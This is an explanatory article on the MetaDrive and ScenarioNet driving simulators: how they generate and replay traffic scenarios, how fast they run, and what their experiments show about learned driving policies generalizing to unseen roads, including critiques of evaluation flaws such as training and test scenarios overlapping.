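# MetaDrive and ScenarioNet: Bolei Zhou's simulators for studying generalization and safety in learned driving

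## What MetaDrive is and how it builds a driving scenario

MetaDrive is an open-source simulator for training and testing software that drives a car. It generates roads and traffic by algorithm, giving researchers thousands of different road layouts, and it can also replay traffic recorded on real streets. A companion tool, ScenarioNet, prepares those recordings. Both come from Bolei Zhou's research group. Researchers use them mainly to test whether learned driving software can handle roads it wasn't trained on and whether it avoids crashes.

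### The trouble with fixed maps

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what the car senses into steering, throttle and braking. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning (RL), which works by trial and error. The policy drives, the simulator returns a number called the reward at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The car crashes constantly early in training, so the training has to happen in simulation. A scenario is a road map plus the road users on it and how they move over a short period.

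Neural networks overfit easily. A policy trained only on one town's streets may do well there but fail in the next town, and researchers can't detect this from its score in the first town. They need a held-out test set, meaning scenarios kept out of training and used only to measure the finished policy. The policy's generalization is how well it does on those scenarios.

Around 2021 the available simulators made this hard to measure. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) pointed out that CARLA, a widely used simulator with realistic graphics, had only about ten towns, all designed by hand and difficult to modify. Ten towns are too few for a large training set and a separate test set. CARLA was also slow, at about 25 simulation steps per second on a PC. Highway-env, a much simpler program, had six typical traffic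 situations.

Their answer was a simulator called PGDrive, the forerunner of MetaDrive. "PG" stands for procedural generation, a video game technique in which an algorithm builds levels from random choices. Scenarios built this way are called synthetic. Zhou and Zhenghao Peng developed PGDrive at the Chinese University of Hong Kong with Quanyi Li, who worked at the AI company SenseTime. Li and Peng were later joint first authors on the MetaDrive paper, which first appeared in September 2021. MetaDrive's project page lists Lan Feng, Qihang Zhang, Zhenghai Xue and Zhou as their co-authors on the 2022 journal version, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*.

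Zhou was already known for methods of interpreting what vision networks have learned. He moved to the University of California, Los Angeles in January 2022 (UCLA Samueli, 2021) and is now an associate professor there. The US National Science Foundation has since funded the work under the name MetaDriverse. A 2023 MetaDriverse poster lists 14,389 downloads.

### Objects, policies and managers

MetaDrive's code has three main kinds of components. Objects are the things in the scene, such as vehicles, lanes and traffic cones. Policies determine what a vehicle does at each step. A policy can be a learned driver, a hand-written rule or a recording. Managers create the objects, assign policies to them and remove them afterwards.

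Every policy has to produce the same kind of output. MetaDrive's *Action and Policy* documentation defines it as two numbers, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1:

- steering angle = (maximum steering angle) × a₁
- engine force = (maximum engine force) × a₂ when a₂ is positive, otherwise zero
- brake force = (maximum brake force) × |a₂| when a₂ is negative, otherwise zero

The maximum values differ between vehicles to add variety. The simulator then moves the world forward, by default a tenth of a second, and the cycle repeats. Because the output format is fixed, a neural network, a person with a steering wheel or a simple rule can drive the same car without other changes.

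The rule that drives most of the synthetic traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle ahead. In its usual form it sets a car's acceleration to

A × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/g)²]

where A is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, g the gap to the vehicle in front and d the desired gap. The desired gap grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car settles towards v₀. Once the gap falls below d, the bracket turns negative and the car brakes. MetaDrive's version also steers around stationary objects.

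For recorded scenes, MetaDrive can instead use log replay, which moves each road user exactly as it moved in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle stops where the original car kept going, the replayed car behind drives into it. MetaDrive's *Environments* documentation shows this collision in a scene from the nuScenes dataset, then shows the same scene with reactive traffic, in which the car behind stops.

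Much of MetaDrive's flexibility comes from the managers. In the ordinary single-car task, a map manager lays out the road, a traffic manager fills it with IDM vehicles, and an agent manager looks after one ego vehicle. A researcher can turn this into something quite different by changing one of them:

- With a multi-agent manager in place of the single-agent one, learned policies drive all the cars. The roundabout version starts with 40 of them and the parking-lot version with 10.
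- With an object manager added, cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles appear at random on the road. This is the basis of the group's safety experiments.
- With a replay manager in charge of traffic, the other cars follow a recording.

MetaDrive's *Build New Env* tutorial starts with an empty world containing a single vehicle, then adds managers while the physics and sensors stay the same. The map manager comes first and has the highest priority because navigation and the car's observations both depend on the map.

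### Building a map block by block

The map manager mainly uses an algorithm called Block Incremental Generation (BIG), which Li, Peng and colleagues introduced with PGDrive. It assembles a road network from standard pieces. PGDrive had seven kinds: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. MetaDrive's current list also includes tollgates and parking lots.

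Formally, a block is a graph whose edges are lanes and whose nodes are the joints between them. Each block also has spawn points, where traffic can appear, and one or more sockets, usually short stretches of straight road where another block can attach. A T-intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four. Each kind of block has its own permitted ranges for parameters such as length, curvature, lane width and number of lanes.

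The user sets n, the number of blocks in the map, and T, the maximum number of tries at each placement. BIG then works as follows:

1. Draw a block type at random, with equal probability for each type, and draw its parameters from the permitted range.
2. Choose a socket on the new block and a socket on the existing network, and rotate the new block so that the two line up.
3. Check whether any lane of the new block crosses any lane already on the map.
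4. If nothing crosses, attach the block and go on to the next one. If something does, throw the block away and return to step 1, up to T times.
5. If all T tries fail, remove the block placed most recently and resume the search from the smaller network.
6. Stop when the network has n blocks.

For example, BIG might build a map of three blocks with T set to 5. It first draws a straight road running east, then a curve that bends left through 135 degrees, so its open end points north-west. The curve crosses nothing, so BIG attaches it. For the third block, BIG draws another 135-degree left-hand curve, with a long straight run-out. The run-out would head due south across the first road, so the crossing test rejects the block, which uses up one of the five tries. On the second try, BIG draws a T-intersection, which fits in the open ground to the north-west and completes the map.

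If all five tries had failed, BIG would have removed the first curve from the map and drawn a new second block. Without this backtracking, the algorithm would get stuck when a road curled in on itself. If the search backtracks to the beginning without success, the program starts again with an empty map.

A user can also choose the order of the blocks and randomize only their shapes. In the current software, the setting "SCrRX" produces a straight road, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection, in that order. One environment also varies the ego vehicle's mass, from 300 to 3,000 kilograms, along with its tyre grip, engine force, braking and steering range, so a policy has to handle unfamiliar vehicles as well as unfamiliar roads.

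### Keeping training and test roads apart

Each synthetic scenario has a seed, a number that fixes the random choices used to generate it. The same seed and settings reproduce the same scenario. This makes it easy to hold out scenarios for testing. The documentation's example trains on seeds 1000 to 1999 and tests on seeds 0 to 199. The test roads are new arrangements of the same set of blocks used for the training roads.

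It is also easy to get wrong. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of whether vision-language models can help a policy anticipate danger, reports such a mistake in its first run. The set-up chose each scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios (100 by default) and taking the remainder, so the supposedly unseen seeds 10000 to 10019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Both methods then had a catastrophe rate of about 40%, which would have wrongly suggested that the vision-language model added nothing in traffic.

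The reported fix was to raise the number of scenarios to 10,000. It is unclear why this would work, because 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero. By the stated formula, the test seeds would still map to scenarios 0 to 19, which would be unseen only if training had avoided them. It seems safer to use separate seed ranges for training and testing, as the documentation's example does, and to check which scenarios actually load.

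### Putting traffic on the road

After the map is built, the traffic manager adds vehicles, drawing for each a type, a target speed, a starting point, a destination and an aggressive or conservative driving style. In PGDrive, it filled D × L × X / 10 starting points, where D is the traffic density in vehicles per lane per 10 metres, L is the total road length in metres and X is the average number of lanes. A density of 0.1 on 400 metres of three-lane road gives 12 vehicles.

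In the current software, the density setting is less closely tied to the number of cars. MetaDrive's documentation says there is no obvious relationship between the two, and reports an average over ten sample maps of 8 vehicles at the default density of 0.1 and about 43 at 0.5.

The 2022 version had two ways of starting the traffic. In respawn mode, vehicles set off immediately, and each one that finished its journey reappeared at a free spawn point, which kept the density steady. In trigger mode, vehicles waited until the ego vehicle came near. For example, cars inside an intersection started moving only when the ego vehicle entered it.

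If all the traffic moves off at the start, much of it may clear the junction before the ego vehicle gets there, and the policy learns little about dealing with other cars. Trigger mode, now the default, addresses this problem. But because it times traffic around the ego vehicle's arrival, the number of close encounters in a synthetic scenario is not an estimate of how often they occur on real roads. The current software also has a "hybrid" mode, which allows respawning cars in trigger mode, and a "basic" mode, which switches off both mechanisms.

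### Plain graphics for speed

MetaDrive's designers gave up realistic images for speed, because RL needs a great many attempts. In 2022 the simulator ran at 300 frames per second with one ego vehicle and 10 rule-driven traffic vehicles, and at 60 with 40 learning cars. If one frame is one simulation step, a million steps take a little under an hour at 300 frames per second. Li, Peng and colleagues gave CARLA's speed as 25 frames per second, at which a million steps take about 11 hours. The comparison somewhat favors MetaDrive, since CARLA does far more work to render the scene.

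The saving is possible because MetaDrive keeps the physics of an object separate from its appearance. The physics engine, Bullet, treats a car as a box with wheels, friction and suspension. The game engine, Panda3D, draws a second model with paintwork and shadows, but training can run without it. In the standard experiments, the policy received three kinds of input instead of camera images: 240 distance readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, a summary of the car's own state (speed, heading, distance to the road edges), and the direction of the next checkpoints on the route. The developers found that policies learned faster from these numbers than from camera images or a top-down map.

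The front page of MetaDrive's current documentation lists speeds of up to 1,500 frames per second on a standard PC and more than 2,000 on a MacBook Pro. It omits how much traffic and which sensors were simulated, so these figures do not show a fivefold speedup since 2022.

Rendering camera images is still slow, although faster than it was. In *ScenarioNet*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe keeping each image in the graphics card's memory, ready for the neural network. This raised the rate for 1920 × 1080 images from 11 to 300 frames per second, but it uses more of the card's memory. They also acknowledge that the simulation itself runs on the main processor in a single thread, and that newer simulators such as Isaac Gym have an advantage here because they run many copies in parallel on a graphics card. MetaDrive users can partly work around this limit by running several copies as separate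 processes.

### The limits of 2022 and what became of them

In 2022, the developers named three main limitations of MetaDrive. Its images were less realistic than CARLA's, its generated scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists, and it had no systematic format for describing scenarios. The developers wanted such a format so they could produce rare, dangerous situations in large numbers.

The upgrade that came with ScenarioNet in 2023 fixed much of this. It improved lighting, shadows and surface materials, though Li and colleagues still listed a shortage of varied 3D models as a weakness that could make the camera output unrealistic. It also introduced a common scenario format, which provides the description the developers had wanted but does not by itself generate dangerous situations.

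MetaDrive now includes pedestrians and cyclists in scenes rebuilt from recordings, and it can handle more than 100 moving and fixed objects at up to 500 frames per second. Its synthetic scenes have changed less. The map format now accepts sidewalks and crosswalks, but the documentation still describes the standard generated environment as road blocks with vehicles scattered on them. A policy trained only in that environment may therefore never have encountered a pedestrian. MetaUrban, a separate simulator, places pedestrians and robots in procedurally generated streets, according to its *Environments* documentation.

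## How ScenarioNet turns recorded traffic into simulations

Recorded traffic includes things that MetaDrive's generated roads lack, such as pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Self-driving companies have published thousands of hours of it. But in 2023 the main datasets (Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes, Lyft L5 and Argoverse) came in different file formats, and most software for using them worked with only one dataset and one kind of research.

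nuPlan's tools, for example, were for imitation learning, which means training a policy to copy recorded drivers. Nocturne, a simulator built on Waymo data, was for RL with many cars at once. As Li and colleagues pointed out, anyone who wanted to do multi-car RL with nuPlan's 1,500 hours of driving had to build a new simulator or find a way to connect nuPlan to Nocturne. Most of these simulators were also flat, top-down views, so they couldn't test software that drives from camera images.

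ScenarioNet converts driving datasets into one common format that the simulator can read. Each dataset needs its own converter, but everything after that step is the same. Li and colleagues name Argoverse among the supported datasets but omit it from their list of finished converters. *DISC* (2025), which presents a dataset of simulated crashes, points to the vehicle motion prediction framework UniTraj, which can convert Argoverse 2.

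### Following one recording

MetaDrive's *Scenario Description* tutorial works through a real Waymo scenario. It lasts nine seconds, divided into 91 time steps, and contains 184 vehicles, 25 pedestrians and 2 cyclists. Only 69 of these 211 road users move. The car that made the recording drives 84 metres.

The converter writes all this to one file with four main parts:

- Map features: lanes and lane lines, stored as rows of points. A lane can also have an outline and links to the lanes before, after and beside it.
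- Objects: the type, size and motion of each road user.
- Traffic lights: the state of each light at each step.
- Metadata: the source dataset, the time stamps, the coordinate system and which car made the recording.

Raw datasets usually store motion frame by frame, so a program has to search every frame to follow one car. ScenarioNet stores motion object by object. Vehicle 327 in the example has a position table with 91 rows of three coordinates, a velocity table with 91 rows of two, and a list of 91 true-or-false entries called "valid". Only 15 of those entries, all consecutive, are true, so the recording covers this vehicle for about a second and a half, during which it moves 5.6 metres. The other 76 rows in each table are padding, which a program would treat as real data if it ignored the "valid" entries.

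ScenarioNet then runs a sanity check, confirming, for instance, that every object has a position and a heading and that every lane has a line of points. It drops scenarios that won't load, but the check doesn't establish that the data are correct. In *GPUDrive*, a later simulator that uses Waymo data, Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) found mislabelled road points, such as a car park exit marked as an impassable edge. These errors put about 2% of the cars' goals out of reach.

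Conversion also cannot add information that a dataset never had. The example scenario has eight traffic lights, and more than a fifth of their entries are "unknown". The ten nuScenes scenarios that come with MetaDrive have no traffic lights, so a traffic-light filter that works on the Waymo samples returns none of them.

A ScenarioNet database is a folder with two small index files. One summarizes each scenario and the other records where its file is. Filtering is one of several operations for building a database. A researcher might keep only scenarios in which the recording car moves more than 10 metres among more than 200 road users. The example meets both conditions. ScenarioNet then writes new index files and leaves the large scenario files where they are. Merging joins several indexes, and splitting makes separate ones for training and testing. Not copying the scenario files saves a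 lot of disk space, but a database stops working if someone moves or deletes the files it points to.

Finally, MetaDrive loads the scenario. Vehicle 327 appears when its "valid" entry turns true, takes its recorded position, heading and velocity at each step, and disappears when the entry turns false. The simulation reproduces what the dataset recorded, which may differ from what was on the street. For example, vehicle 530 is a parked car, but its 86 valid steps have gaps, so it disappears and reappears. Something probably blocked the sensors' view of it briefly.

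### When the ego vehicle leaves the recording

So far the simulation is a copy of the recording. That changes once the policy being tested drives differently from the original driver.

Under log replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths no matter what the tested policy does, which causes false rear-end collisions like the nuScenes one described earlier. Log replay can also make a test too easy. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the same gap opens for any policy, even one that gave the driver no reason to yield.

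The alternative is to let IDM control the traffic. In the 2022 version of MetaDrive, IDM cars started from their recorded positions and then drove independently of the recording, so the scene gradually diverged from it. ScenarioNet's version keeps each car on its recorded path and changes only its speed, braking when it detects objects on the path ahead. In MetaDrive's example program for recorded scenes, replay is the default and the option "--reactive_traffic" switches to IDM.

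This removes many of the false collisions, but the other drivers still can't swerve or change lanes to avoid the ego vehicle. They also yield too reliably, so a policy that cuts in sharply may avoid a collision only because the car behind always tries to brake. Log replay therefore probably overstates the danger of departing from the recording, while IDM may understate it. Testing a policy both ways would at least show how much its collision rate depends on this choice.

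Learned traffic can react in more ways. Kazemkhani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train cars that can maneuver and negotiate without sticking to a recorded path, although they describe these cars as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals. *SceneStreamer*, from Zhou's group (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), instead uses a neural network to generate traffic one step at a time. At each step it generates the traffic lights, then the road users present, then their movements. Cars can enter and leave the scene.

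In ScenarioNet's single-car task, the policy receives ten points along the recorded path, two metres apart, and the episode ends if the car strays 2.5 metres from that path. In *V-Max*, an RL framework for driving, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) explain that a recorded path can reveal too much about what the original driver did. If the path ends just before a junction, the driver may have stopped there for a red light, and a policy can then stop in the right place without noticing the light. V-Max instead constructs ten possible routes by following the lanes from the car's starting point.

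### Making every car a learner

Another way to get responsive traffic is to have every car learn to drive. MetaDrive's 2022 benchmark does this in five crowded scenes and on generated maps of three blocks. Each car earns reward for its own progress, so the cars are neither teammates nor simply opponents. In the tollgate scene, cars must stop for three seconds before passing, and in the parking lot scene, they may reverse to make room.

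The simplest method tested was independent PPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard RL algorithm, and "independent" means that each car treats the others as part of its surroundings. Zhou's group had developed an alternative called Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), in which each car also has a stake in how its neighbors do. Its training reward is

cos(φ) × (own reward) + sin(φ) × (average reward of nearby cars)

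where "nearby" means within 40 metres. At φ = 0 the car is purely selfish, and at φ = 90° it cares only about its neighbors. CoPO adjusts φ during training to improve the result for the whole group.

The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread between training runs.

| Scene | Independent PPO | CoPO |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40 cars) | 64.6 ± 5.2 | 73.7 ± 4.6 |
| Tollgate (40 cars) | 74.7 ± 15.8 | 79.7 ± 13.9 |
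| Intersection (30 cars) | 73.9 ± 9.2 | 77.8 ± 3.0 |
| Bottleneck (20 cars) | 74.2 ± 15.9 | 73.4 ± 16.7 |
| Parking lot (10 cars) | 20.9 ± 5.7 | 21.0 ± 3.6 |
| Generated map | 83.8 ± 4.4 | 80.2 ± 4.2 |

The roundabout is the only setting where CoPO clearly leads the other methods, apart from a curriculum method that moves from easier to harder training and did better, at 81.5%. No method did well in the parking lot.

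Li and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on recorded Waymo scenes. PPO had a success rate of 0.58 and CoPO 0.57, so coordination made no measurable difference. The standard for success was weak, because a car only had to cover more than 95% of its recorded route without straying 10 metres from it, and crashes didn't end the episode. The PPO cars crashed an average of 2.8 times per episode, so some of the successful ones may well have hit something.

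The imitation methods did much worse, with success rates between 0.02 and 0.22. One reason is that the recordings contain no actions. Ordinary imitation learning needs examples of what a driver saw paired with what the driver did. The Waymo data give a car's position from moment to moment but not its steering, throttle or braking. The researchers tried two ways around this:

- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish recorded movements from simulated ones. It compares pairs of successive states, so it doesn't need the actions. The policy earns reward for fooling this network. Success was 0.19 to 0.22.
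- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) was given an extra model that guesses which action led from one state to the next. This model learned from the simulated cars' own driving while the policy was still training, so its early guesses were probably poor. Success was 0.02 to 0.15.

PPO had an easier task because its reward was mainly the distance travelled along the recorded path, which is close to what the success rate measures. The experiment therefore shows that this reward works well for following routes, but it is weak evidence of which method produces the most human-like traffic.

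With simpler physics, a program can calculate the missing actions. GPUDrive offers a model, borrowed from an earlier simulator called Waymax, in which a car's heading θ changes over a time step Δt by

s × (vΔt + ½aΔt²)

where s is the steering command, v the speed and a the acceleration. The recording gives the headings and speeds. The change in speed gives a, and dividing the change in heading by the bracket then gives s, as long as the car is moving. The price is some realism, because in this model a long truck turns exactly like a small car.

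### Openpilot and the need for realistic images

Because MetaDrive can render camera images, ScenarioNet can also test complete driving systems. Li and colleagues connected it to Openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which steers a car from camera images. Openpilot's navigation was still in beta, so they used only a small set of mostly lane-keeping scenarios on roads without forks. They showed Openpilot keeping its lane, turning right, stopping at traffic lights and driving through them.

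They called the system robust in common situations but reported no success rate or number of trials. The test is better evidence that the connection works than that Openpilot drives safely.

comma.ai found the simulator useful all the same. It keeps its own copy, or fork, of MetaDrive, and made MetaDrive its default simulator for running Openpilot on a PC, replacing CARLA. The purpose was modest: checking interface changes and basic functions with software that is easy to install.

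Li and colleagues hoped to make MetaDrive's camera images more realistic by rebuilding streets and vehicles from driving videos, or by using neural networks to produce new camera views. comma.ai took a different approach to training, described in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, which uses simulated video, including frames generated by a neural network. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* announce a driving model trained entirely in a learned simulation, with no hand-made 3D models.

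Zhou's group built a much larger collection of 3D models for *MetaUrban* (2024), which simulates small machines traveling short distances on sidewalks and in other public spaces. It has 10,000 obstacles and 1,100 human figures, each with 2,314 movements.

### Faster simulators

MetaDrive's other main limit was the speed of its single-threaded simulation. *Waymax* (2023) runs Waymo scenarios on graphics cards and similar hardware. Unlike ScenarioNet, it is also differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the outcome. GPUDrive followed in 2024 and reached more than a million steps per second. According to Charraut and colleagues, simulators of this kind are about 100 to 1,000 times faster than MetaDrive.

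The gain in practice is smaller. GPUDrive's own training software processes 30 million steps an hour on a consumer graphics card, or about 8,300 per second. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) measured GPUDrive at 11,000 agent steps per second on a consumer card and 22,000 on a server card. An agent step moves one car forward by one time step. In 2022, MetaDrive ran at 60 frames per second with 40 learning cars, or about 2,400 agent steps per second if each frame is one step. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

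Traffic can also be simulated quickly without a graphics card. PufferDrive and TerraZero, the two fastest systems in Wu and colleagues' single-card comparison, run the traffic on the main processor in C and use the graphics card for the neural network. With a server card, PufferDrive reached 745,000 agent steps per second and TerraZero 1.3 million. TerraZero is Wu and colleagues' own system, but Emerge Lab (2025) also reports a high speed for PufferDrive, 300,000 steps per second. It says training on 10,000 Waymo scenarios took about 15 minutes, compared with 24 hours in earlier work. Much of MetaDrive's speed disadvantage therefore probably comes from running in Python and simulating more detail, rather than from using the main processor.

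To save time, these simulators don't render camera images, and most use simple formulas for how a car moves. *SceneFactory* (2026) uses graphics cards to simulate Waymo scenes with detailed vehicle physics, but it flattens the ground and allows at most 16 vehicles per scene.

MetaDrive is therefore no longer the obvious choice for training on a very large scale if the policy doesn't need camera images. ScenarioNet's format has remained more useful. V-Max includes an extension called ScenarioMax, which lets Waymax use datasets other than Waymo's. *HetroD* (2026), a dataset of mixed traffic filmed by drones, comes with a converter to ScenarioNet, but it also needs converters for ScenarioMax, GPUDrive and another common format, trajdata. Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026) defined another format, which they describe as similar to ScenarioNet's, in *ScenarioCharacterization*, a toolkit for finding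 risky moments in recordings. Researchers now have several common formats to choose from, so the original problem is only partly solved.

Some of the newest work uses almost no recorded motion. TerraZero takes only the road maps from Waymo and nuPlan and fills them with generated traffic, including construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Wu and colleagues argue that most recorded driving is routine, so a policy trained only on recordings rarely encounters the situations it most needs to learn.

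## Do policies trained in these simulators cope with unseen roads?

Policies trained on enough roads cope with new ones that resemble them. Moving from synthetic roads to recorded ones is much harder. In the group's experiments, policies trained only on synthetic scenarios did worse in recorded traffic than policies trained on recordings, and generating more synthetic maps didn't help.

### What the policy sees and what counts as success

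In the MetaDrive experiments of 2022, the policy steered, accelerated and braked using the laser-scanner readings and other numbers described earlier, including the positions of checkpoints about 50 metres apart along its route. At each step it earned

(metres moved along the lane) + 0.1 × (speed ÷ 80 km/h)

On the last step, the policy instead received 10 points for reaching the destination, or lost 5 for crashing or leaving the road. The developers reported the share of episodes that ended in success, in a crash or off the road. They preferred these rates to total reward because a long road yields more reward than a short one for equally good driving.

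ScenarioNet's 2023 experiment used different rules. The policy had 120 laser readings with some random noise, and it followed a recorded path. An episode could end in three ways:

- Success: the car reached the destination.
- Out of road: it strayed 2.5 metres from the recorded path.
- Timeout: it took 50 steps longer than the recording, which is five seconds at MetaDrive's default step length.

A crash ended the episode in 2022 but not in 2023, so a "successful" car in the later experiment may have hit something. The 2023 reward also did little to discourage collisions. The car earned 2 points for each metre of progress and lost 2 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. Crossing a solid line carried no penalty, because the cars that recorded the data sometimes left the marked roadway to get around cones. The 2023 success rate therefore measures whether the car followed its route in time,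 and is a poor measure of safety.

### More training maps

The 2022 experiments began with synthetic roads. The developers trained policies on growing numbers of maps and tested them on held-out maps, repeating each run five times. They used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly.

Policies trained on a single map did far better on that map than on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, test success rose, and crashes and road departures fell sharply. Eventually the policies did about as well on the test maps as on the training maps. SAC trained more steadily than PPO.

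The result shows that policies can learn to handle new arrangements of familiar blocks, with the same rule-driven traffic.

More training data also helped with recorded traffic. The developers trained SAC on nine training sets of different sizes, drawn from 1,000 Waymo scenarios, and tested it on 100 others. Once the training set passed 100 scenarios, the policies did slightly better on the test set than on the training set, which is unusual. The developers suggest that this happened because people had picked the test scenarios carefully, while the training set still contained noisy and invalid ones. If so, the test set was probably easier than ordinary Waymo data, and the success rates on it somewhat overstate how well the policies would do on such data.

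### From synthetic roads to recorded ones

The developers then tested the PPO policies trained on synthetic maps in the Waymo scenarios. Training on more synthetic maps had greatly improved performance on synthetic test roads, but it didn't help here. They concluded that adding more synthetic maps can't close the gap between synthetic and real roads.

Part of that gap may come from the traffic rather than the roads. The other cars in the synthetic scenarios used IDM and braked for the ego vehicle, while those in the Waymo scenarios used log replay and ignored it. A policy that had learned to rely on other cars braking would have trouble in the Waymo test even on a familiar road. The experiment changed the roads and the traffic together, so it can't show how much each mattered.

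In a final experiment, the developers trained SAC on sets of 100 scenarios in which 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% were real. As the share of real scenarios rose, the trained policies succeeded more often on the Waymo test but less often in training. The drop in training success suggests that the real scenarios were harder to learn.

### ScenarioNet's larger test

Li and colleagues used ScenarioNet to repeat the comparison with 400 times as much data. They trained five PPO policies on each of three sets of 40,000 scenarios: one from nuPlan's Boston recordings, one from MetaDrive's generator, and one with 20,000 from each. They tested all 15 policies on 5,000 held-out nuPlan scenarios. Cars behind the ego vehicle used IDM, so they could brake for it.

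The policies trained on nuPlan reached their destination more often than those trained on synthetic scenarios. The policies trained on the mixture did best.

This is good evidence that the choice of training data matters, but the test favored the nuPlan policies, whose training and test scenarios came from the same city. No policy was trained on Waymo for comparison, so the advantage of real data may be partly an advantage of Boston data. The database contains 50,261 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 280 hours of driving in one city, so many clips probably show the same streets. Unless the training and test sets were split by street, some of the "unseen" scenarios had new traffic on familiar roads.

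### Why the synthetic policies ran out of time

The policies trained on synthetic scenarios often failed by timing out. Li and colleagues say these policies had not learned to drive at high speed and wouldn't move until other vehicles were far away. The dataset statistics suggest that this hesitation was the bigger problem.

| Average per scenario, or share of scenarios | Waymo | nuPlan (Boston) | Synthetic |
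|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by the ego vehicle | 137 m | 95 m | 226 m |
| Vehicles | 90 | 54 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Scenarios with an intersection | 71% | 57% | 36% |
| Scenarios with cones or barriers | 0% | 100% | 39% |

The policy has about 25 seconds to finish an average nuPlan trip of 95 metres, which requires an average speed of only 14 km/h. Some trips are faster, but top speed can't be the main difficulty in a typical one. The synthetic scenarios differ more clearly in crowding. They have less than a fifth as many vehicles as the nuPlan scenarios and no pedestrians, so a policy trained on them has had little practice at moving through dense traffic.

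The paper describes the synthetic traffic as much denser than this, at 15 vehicles per 100 metres, which doesn't fit an average of 10 vehicles per scenario. The figure may refer to a density setting of 0.15, which would give about 10 vehicles on 226 metres of three-lane road under PGDrive's formula.

Almost all of the synthetic scenarios include a curve, but only about 20% of the real ones do. Policies trained on a mixture of the two strayed from the path least often, so Li and colleagues credit the mixture's success to the extra practice on curves.

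They also used TrafficGen, a neural network that learns to place vehicles on a map, to compare the databases. It turns each scene into a long list of numbers, which t-SNE reduces to a point on a plot, with similar scenes close together. In a plot of 1,000 scenes from each database, the synthetic scenes formed their own clusters, while the Waymo and nuPlan scenes were much more alike. Only two synthetic scenes, both intersections, appeared among the real ones.

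The plot agrees with the driving results, but it is rough evidence. t-SNE is better at showing which points are neighbors than how far apart two groups are. Also, each point represents a single moment, so the plot can't show differences in how traffic behaves over time.

### Training from easy to hard

The 2023 policies learned from a curriculum, which starts with easy scenarios and moves on to harder ones. Li and colleagues gave each scenario a difficulty score:

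difficulty = (distance driven) × (total curvature of the path)

They sorted the 40,000 scenarios by this score and divided them into 100 levels of 400. A policy had to succeed in 75% of a level's scenarios before moving up.

One reason for this was memory. Training five policies at once, with 20 simulator processes each, takes 100 processes. A scenario uses about 10 MB, so keeping the whole training set in every process would need

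40,000 scenarios × 100 processes × 10 MB = 40 TB

With the curriculum, the 20 processes training a policy share out the 400 scenarios of the current level, so each holds only 20:

20 scenarios × 100 processes × 10 MB = 20 GB

The curriculum also improved the driving. Without it, policies trained on nuPlan had poor success rates throughout training and did worse on the test. The reason is less clear, because the curriculum both orders the scenarios and makes the policy practice the same 400 until it can handle most of them. The repetition may matter as much as the order.

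The difficulty score is crude because it ignores traffic. A straight drive through a packed junction scores zero. Only about a fifth of the real scenarios have bends, so the score is a poor measure of how hard most of them are.

### Do the two mixture results conflict?

In 2022, the best training set contained only real scenarios, but in 2023, replacing half of the real scenarios with synthetic ones improved the result. The experiments differed in several ways.

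| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenarios | 100 | 40,000 |
| Algorithm | SAC | PPO |
| Real data | Waymo | nuPlan (Boston) |
| Route guidance | Checkpoints about 50 m apart | Points 2 m apart |
| Real shares tested | 0, 30, 50, 70, 100% | 0, 50, 100% |

The most important difference is probably the size of the dataset. The Waymo experiment had shown that policies trained on as few as 50 real scenarios still improved a lot with more. Halving 100 scenarios leaves only that many, whereas halving 40,000 leaves 20,000, so the policy loses much less.

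In return, the mixture contains many more curved paths. If 20% of nuPlan scenarios have bends, the all-real set has about 8,000 curved paths and the mixture about 24,000. Practice on curves was especially valuable in the 2023 task, because drifting 2.5 metres from the path ended the episode.

The results are therefore compatible. Real scenarios are the better choice when there is very little data, but when there is a lot, synthetic scenarios can supply road shapes that the recordings lack.

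The second half of that conclusion is less secure because the mixture policies trained for 80 million steps and the others for only 20 million. Li and colleagues explain that the mixture needed more steps to reach the top level of the curriculum. This suggests that the other policies had already finished their curricula, but they might still have improved with more training. Training on nuPlan alone for 80 million steps would settle the question.

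It would also be useful to test training on all 40,000 nuPlan scenarios plus extra synthetic ones. Synthetic scenarios take almost no effort to generate, so in practice there is little reason to replace real data with them.

### When test scenarios aren't really unseen

All these comparisons depend on keeping the test scenarios out of training. The seed mistake in *Seeing Before Colliding*, described earlier, shows how easily the two can overlap. Enlarging the pool from 100 scenarios to 10,000 didn't fix it, because the remainder rule still mapped the test seeds to scenarios 0 to 19.

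The same two researchers, Tetteh and Fleming, corrected this in September 2026. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, they treat all their MetaDrive results as in-distribution, meaning the test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios.

The researchers didn't record which scenarios came up in training, so the overlap between training and test scenarios is unknown. It may be fairly small. Each policy trained for a million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, which makes at least 1,000 episodes. If training picked scenarios evenly from a pool of 10,000, a given test scenario had about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 episodes, or 33% in 4,000 shorter ones. With a pool of 100, it would almost certainly have appeared. The larger pool probably reduced the overlap, but the test scenarios still weren't held out from training.

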